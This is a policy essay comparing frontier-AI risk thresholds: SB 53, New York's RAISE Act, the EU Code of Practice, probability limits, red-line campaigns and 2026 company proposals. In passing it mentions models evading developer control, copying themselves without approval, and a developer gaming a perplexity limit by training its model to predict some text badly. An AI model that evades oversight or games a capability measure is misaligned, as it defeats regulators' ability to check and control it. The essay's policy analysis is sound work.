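SB 53 also puts numbers on harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
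- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The law sets a number for the size of the harm but describes its likelihood only as "material", which one developer could read as a chance of 1 in 100 and another as 1 in a million.

The definition is stricter on marginal risk than most company policies. It excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore point out that a textbook contains what its chatbot says, but companies cannot each excuse their own models by citing one another's.

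But the definition only determines what developers must assess and report. Each large developer sets its own capability thresholds, and the state can fine it up to $1 million, at most 0.2% of its yearly revenue, for breaking its own framework. A developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic rewrote its framework eight weeks after the law took effect.

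California's legislature considered the benefits of AI when it wrote the law. In its findings, it cited medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science, and said that regulation should balance such benefits against the risks. Developers have little need to argue for these benefits again, because the law doesn't forbid any model.

### Bans that lawmakers removed

California and New York both started with bills that included prohibitions. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024, as a stricter version of SB 53. SB 1047 barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that judging models by size could miss small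 dangerous ones and hold back useful innovation. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold, so he was evidently willing to accept a size threshold once the ban was removed.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the act originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the final text loosened the requirements after pressure from the technology industry.

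Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and the agreed amendments in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It now requires the same frameworks and reports as California's SB 53 and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, although lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to just over 50 makes the act look stricter. Illinois has since passed a similar law covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws.

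A court deciding whether a risk is "unreasonable" normally considers how burdensome it would be to avoid and how valuable the activity is, so developers could probably have pleaded benefits under either of these two bills. Both bans failed anyway, so they don't clearly support the claim that thresholds fail because they leave out benefits. The industry seems to have objected to anyone else having the power to stop a release, much as governments had objected to the Red Cross judging their weapons.

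OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### Europe's blank threshold

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a ban. Signing is voluntary but gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs must divide each systemic risk into measurable tiers, mostly defined by what a model can do, and explain which tiers it will accept. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce the risk and, if necessary, withhold or withdraw the model.

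The Code therefore contains a prohibitive threshold, but each developer sets the level. A company that values its product highly can set a higher level than a cautious rival. The Commission can challenge a developer's reasoning, but the Code gives it no figure to enforce.

### Limits on probability

A regulator could instead set a maximum probability for a harm of a given size. For example, it might forbid a developer to run more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills more than 50 people. Aviation regulators already use such limits, and expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to be no more likely than about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can estimate that rate by testing parts and combining their failure rates, but nobody has comparable data on AI disasters.

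At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU said they would work on thresholds for severe AI risks. Sixteen companies promised to publish their own, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). To help with this work, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) proposed thresholds for eight kinds of risk, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and economic disruption, in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They advised aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds, because good data might not be available until the harm has happened.

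To apply the 1 in 10,000 limit, a regulator would have to turn it into something a developer can test, such as a score on a written exam about laboratory problems. The steps might go as follows, with invented figures:

1. *Attempts.* Five unskilled groups a year try to use the model to make a biological weapon. This is very uncertain, since the police know only about the attempts they detect.
2. *Safeguards.* One group in a hundred gets past the model's safeguards, which makes 0.05 assisted attempts a year. Testers can measure how often known tricks work, but not the tricks that nobody has tried yet.
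3. *Allowed help.* Dividing 1 in 10,000 by 0.05 gives 0.002, so the model may add 0.2 percentage points to the chance that an assisted attempt succeeds. This step is only arithmetic.
4. *Stages of the work.* An attack has five hard stages, and a novice without help completes each one 20% of the time. The chance of completing all five is 0.2^5, or 0.00032. Adding 0.002 gives 0.00232, whose fifth root is about 0.30, so the model may raise a novice's success at each stage from 20% to 30%. Both the number of stages and the 20% are guesses. The stages are also not really independent, because someone who is good at one is probably good at the others.
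5. *Test score.* In trials on harmless substitutes, novices complete 25% of stages with a model that scores 60% on the exam and 35% with one that scores 80%. A straight line between these results puts the limit at a score of about 70%. The line rests on two trials, and real attackers may behave differently from volunteers.

If there are fifty attempts a year instead of five, the maximum score falls to about 54%. If the developer persuades the regulator that its safeguards stop 99.7% of attempts instead of 99%, the maximum rises to about 85%. A developer can therefore greatly change a seemingly objective score by arguing about figures that nobody can check. Regulators can avoid some of this by using probability limits only to help set a capability threshold, then judging each model by that threshold alone.

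Applying a probability limit involves no weighing of benefits, which matters less as the potential harm grows. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing 1,000 people amounts to one expected death every ten years. A model that brought one useful medicine to patients slightly sooner could save more people than that, so a balancing test would accept a much higher risk. The same chance of killing everyone alive amounts to more than 800,000 expected deaths a year, and few products save that many people.

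### The campaign for red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines sets no numerical threshold. More than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures launched it at the United Nations in September 2025, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used to do. They gave examples, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human approval, but left the choice of lines to governments. A month later, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement asking for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Lifting the ban would require strong public support and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely, but not evidence of its benefits.

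The American government responded to the Global Call within days, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. The UN had already set up a scientific panel and a yearly conference on AI, but neither can ban anything. More recent steps have not banned anything either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents and cites a White House accord that recommends placing independent evaluators inside AI companies.

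Governments have been more willing to ban particular uses of AI. For example, the AI Act forbids scoring citizens on their social behaviour when this leads to unjustified treatment, and it forbids the police to use live facial recognition in public places. The second ban has exceptions for finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating people suspected of serious crimes, so lawmakers accounted for the largest benefits in writing it. These bans don't set an ability threshold, and they leave developers free to build powerful general-purpose models.

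### What the companies proposed in late 2026

After the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, several companies asked for limits on themselves and their rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made his first proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) in September and gave more detail in its November sequel. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, set out theirs in *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) followed in December.

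| Proposal | What someone measures | What happens at the line | Who can change or waive it | How benefits count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: shared limits | How far AI exceeds people, perhaps using perplexity | Developers must show that safeguards are sufficient before going further | Not specified, though limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve | As a reason to keep building AI, but not as an excuse for missing safeguards |
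| Amodei: waiting period | Days since a company finished a significantly more capable model, at first 60 to 90 | Until the time is up, the company may not use the model to improve future models | A government agency could lengthen the wait | Other uses of the model can go ahead |
| Amodei: power to block | Whether the risk to the public is "unacceptable" | The government can block training, internal use or release | The government, under a set procedure | "Unacceptable" leaves room to weigh them |
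| Microsoft: graduated limits | Results of compulsory government tests, and how independently AI carries out AI research | More safeguards first, then possibly restrictions on computing power | Governments | Limits should preserve research that people direct with AI's help |

### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested the yardstick a week earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI gains new abilities mainly by getting better at predicting text, and that developers could therefore compare their models by perplexity. The measure goes down as a model improves. For a text of *N* tokens, where the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually came next,

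log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of about 0.69. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to pass a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

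Davidmanheim objects that log-perplexity scores aren't comparable between companies, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a 1 in 16 chance. If the first treats the word as one token, its log-perplexity for the word is 2.77. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a 1 in 4 chance, its average per token is 1.39. The second model appears far better, although both predict the word equally well. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit would stop Anthropic first. OpenAI staff replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the scores are easy to adjust. They are probably right that adjustment is easy, since developers could measure perplexity per character.

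Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the same post, argued that a developer could worsen its model's perplexity while barely reducing the abilities it cares about, for example by training the model to predict some commercially useless kind of text badly. Davidmanheim answered that most other measures would be easier to manipulate, though he agreed that a developer could do this on a known set of texts. They also agreed that limiting the original model's perplexity is insufficient, because developers add a lot of ability after the first stage of training, through methods such as reinforcement learning.

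Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, concluded that the proposal amounts to having no limits. That is a fair description of the proposal so far, since no limit has been set, but it is too harsh on the idea, because a limit that holds until people can monitor the next models would be a real constraint.

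### Waiting periods

Amodei's waiting period is easier to enforce, because an inspector can count days without having to predict a disaster. Deciding which models count as "significantly" more capable still requires judgement. The rule is meant to prevent AI from designing its own successors faster than people can check them. Relatively little would be lost, because a company could sell a new model to hospitals or software firms while it waited to use the model for AI research. The main loss would be a delay in later improvements to AI.

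The small sacrifice would also have a small effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are middle values from a model with very wide ranges. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. On Lifland's figures, the initial waiting period would provide only a fraction of that time. To gain the rest, the agency would have to lengthen the wait a lot, or governments would have to use the power to block models.

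Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimates that continuing it would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little does not help and the driver has to stop.

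Amodei rejects calls for a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He says that AI has great benefits, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that careful developers can make the risks very small. Lifland disagrees that careful developers can do this. He thinks safety would require many years of slower progress, and so probably an agreement with China. Both take AI's benefits into account, but they disagree about how dangerous it is and how long it would take to make it safe.

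Lifland and Stein-Perlman would both rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that pass a capability threshold. With a cap, nobody has to decide how dangerous a model is or design a test that developers cannot manipulate. A cap also slows research into better training methods, which would continue under a capability threshold while a finished model waited for approval. But it would hold back harmless research too, and better methods would gradually let companies do more with the same computing power.

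Amodei does not want a federal law to replace other controls. He says that states should be free to go further in most areas and that a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Under this approach, a fixed threshold would set a minimum, and courts could still ask in each case whether the company had taken reasonable care.

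### A ban on code-breaking AI

Microsoft proposes compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before their release and wants legislation to establish stronger powers before a crisis. Microsoft does not give a test score at which those powers would apply. *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plan would let officials halt releases by mid-2027 and would bar companies from AI built to break encryption.

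Like the weapons treaties, the encryption ban names a forbidden object rather than setting a level of harm. It might be easier to agree on than a perplexity limit, because banks, governments and ordinary internet users all depend on encryption. But the word "built" may cause problems. The protocol on blinding lasers covers weapons specifically designed to blind, which an army is unlikely to develop by accident. A general-purpose model, however, could learn to break codes as a side effect of being trained to be good at mathematics, and the same ability helps cryptographers find weaknesses before criminals do. A ban based on purpose would miss that model, and widening it to cover any model with the ability would also forbid some of the research that keeps encryption secure.
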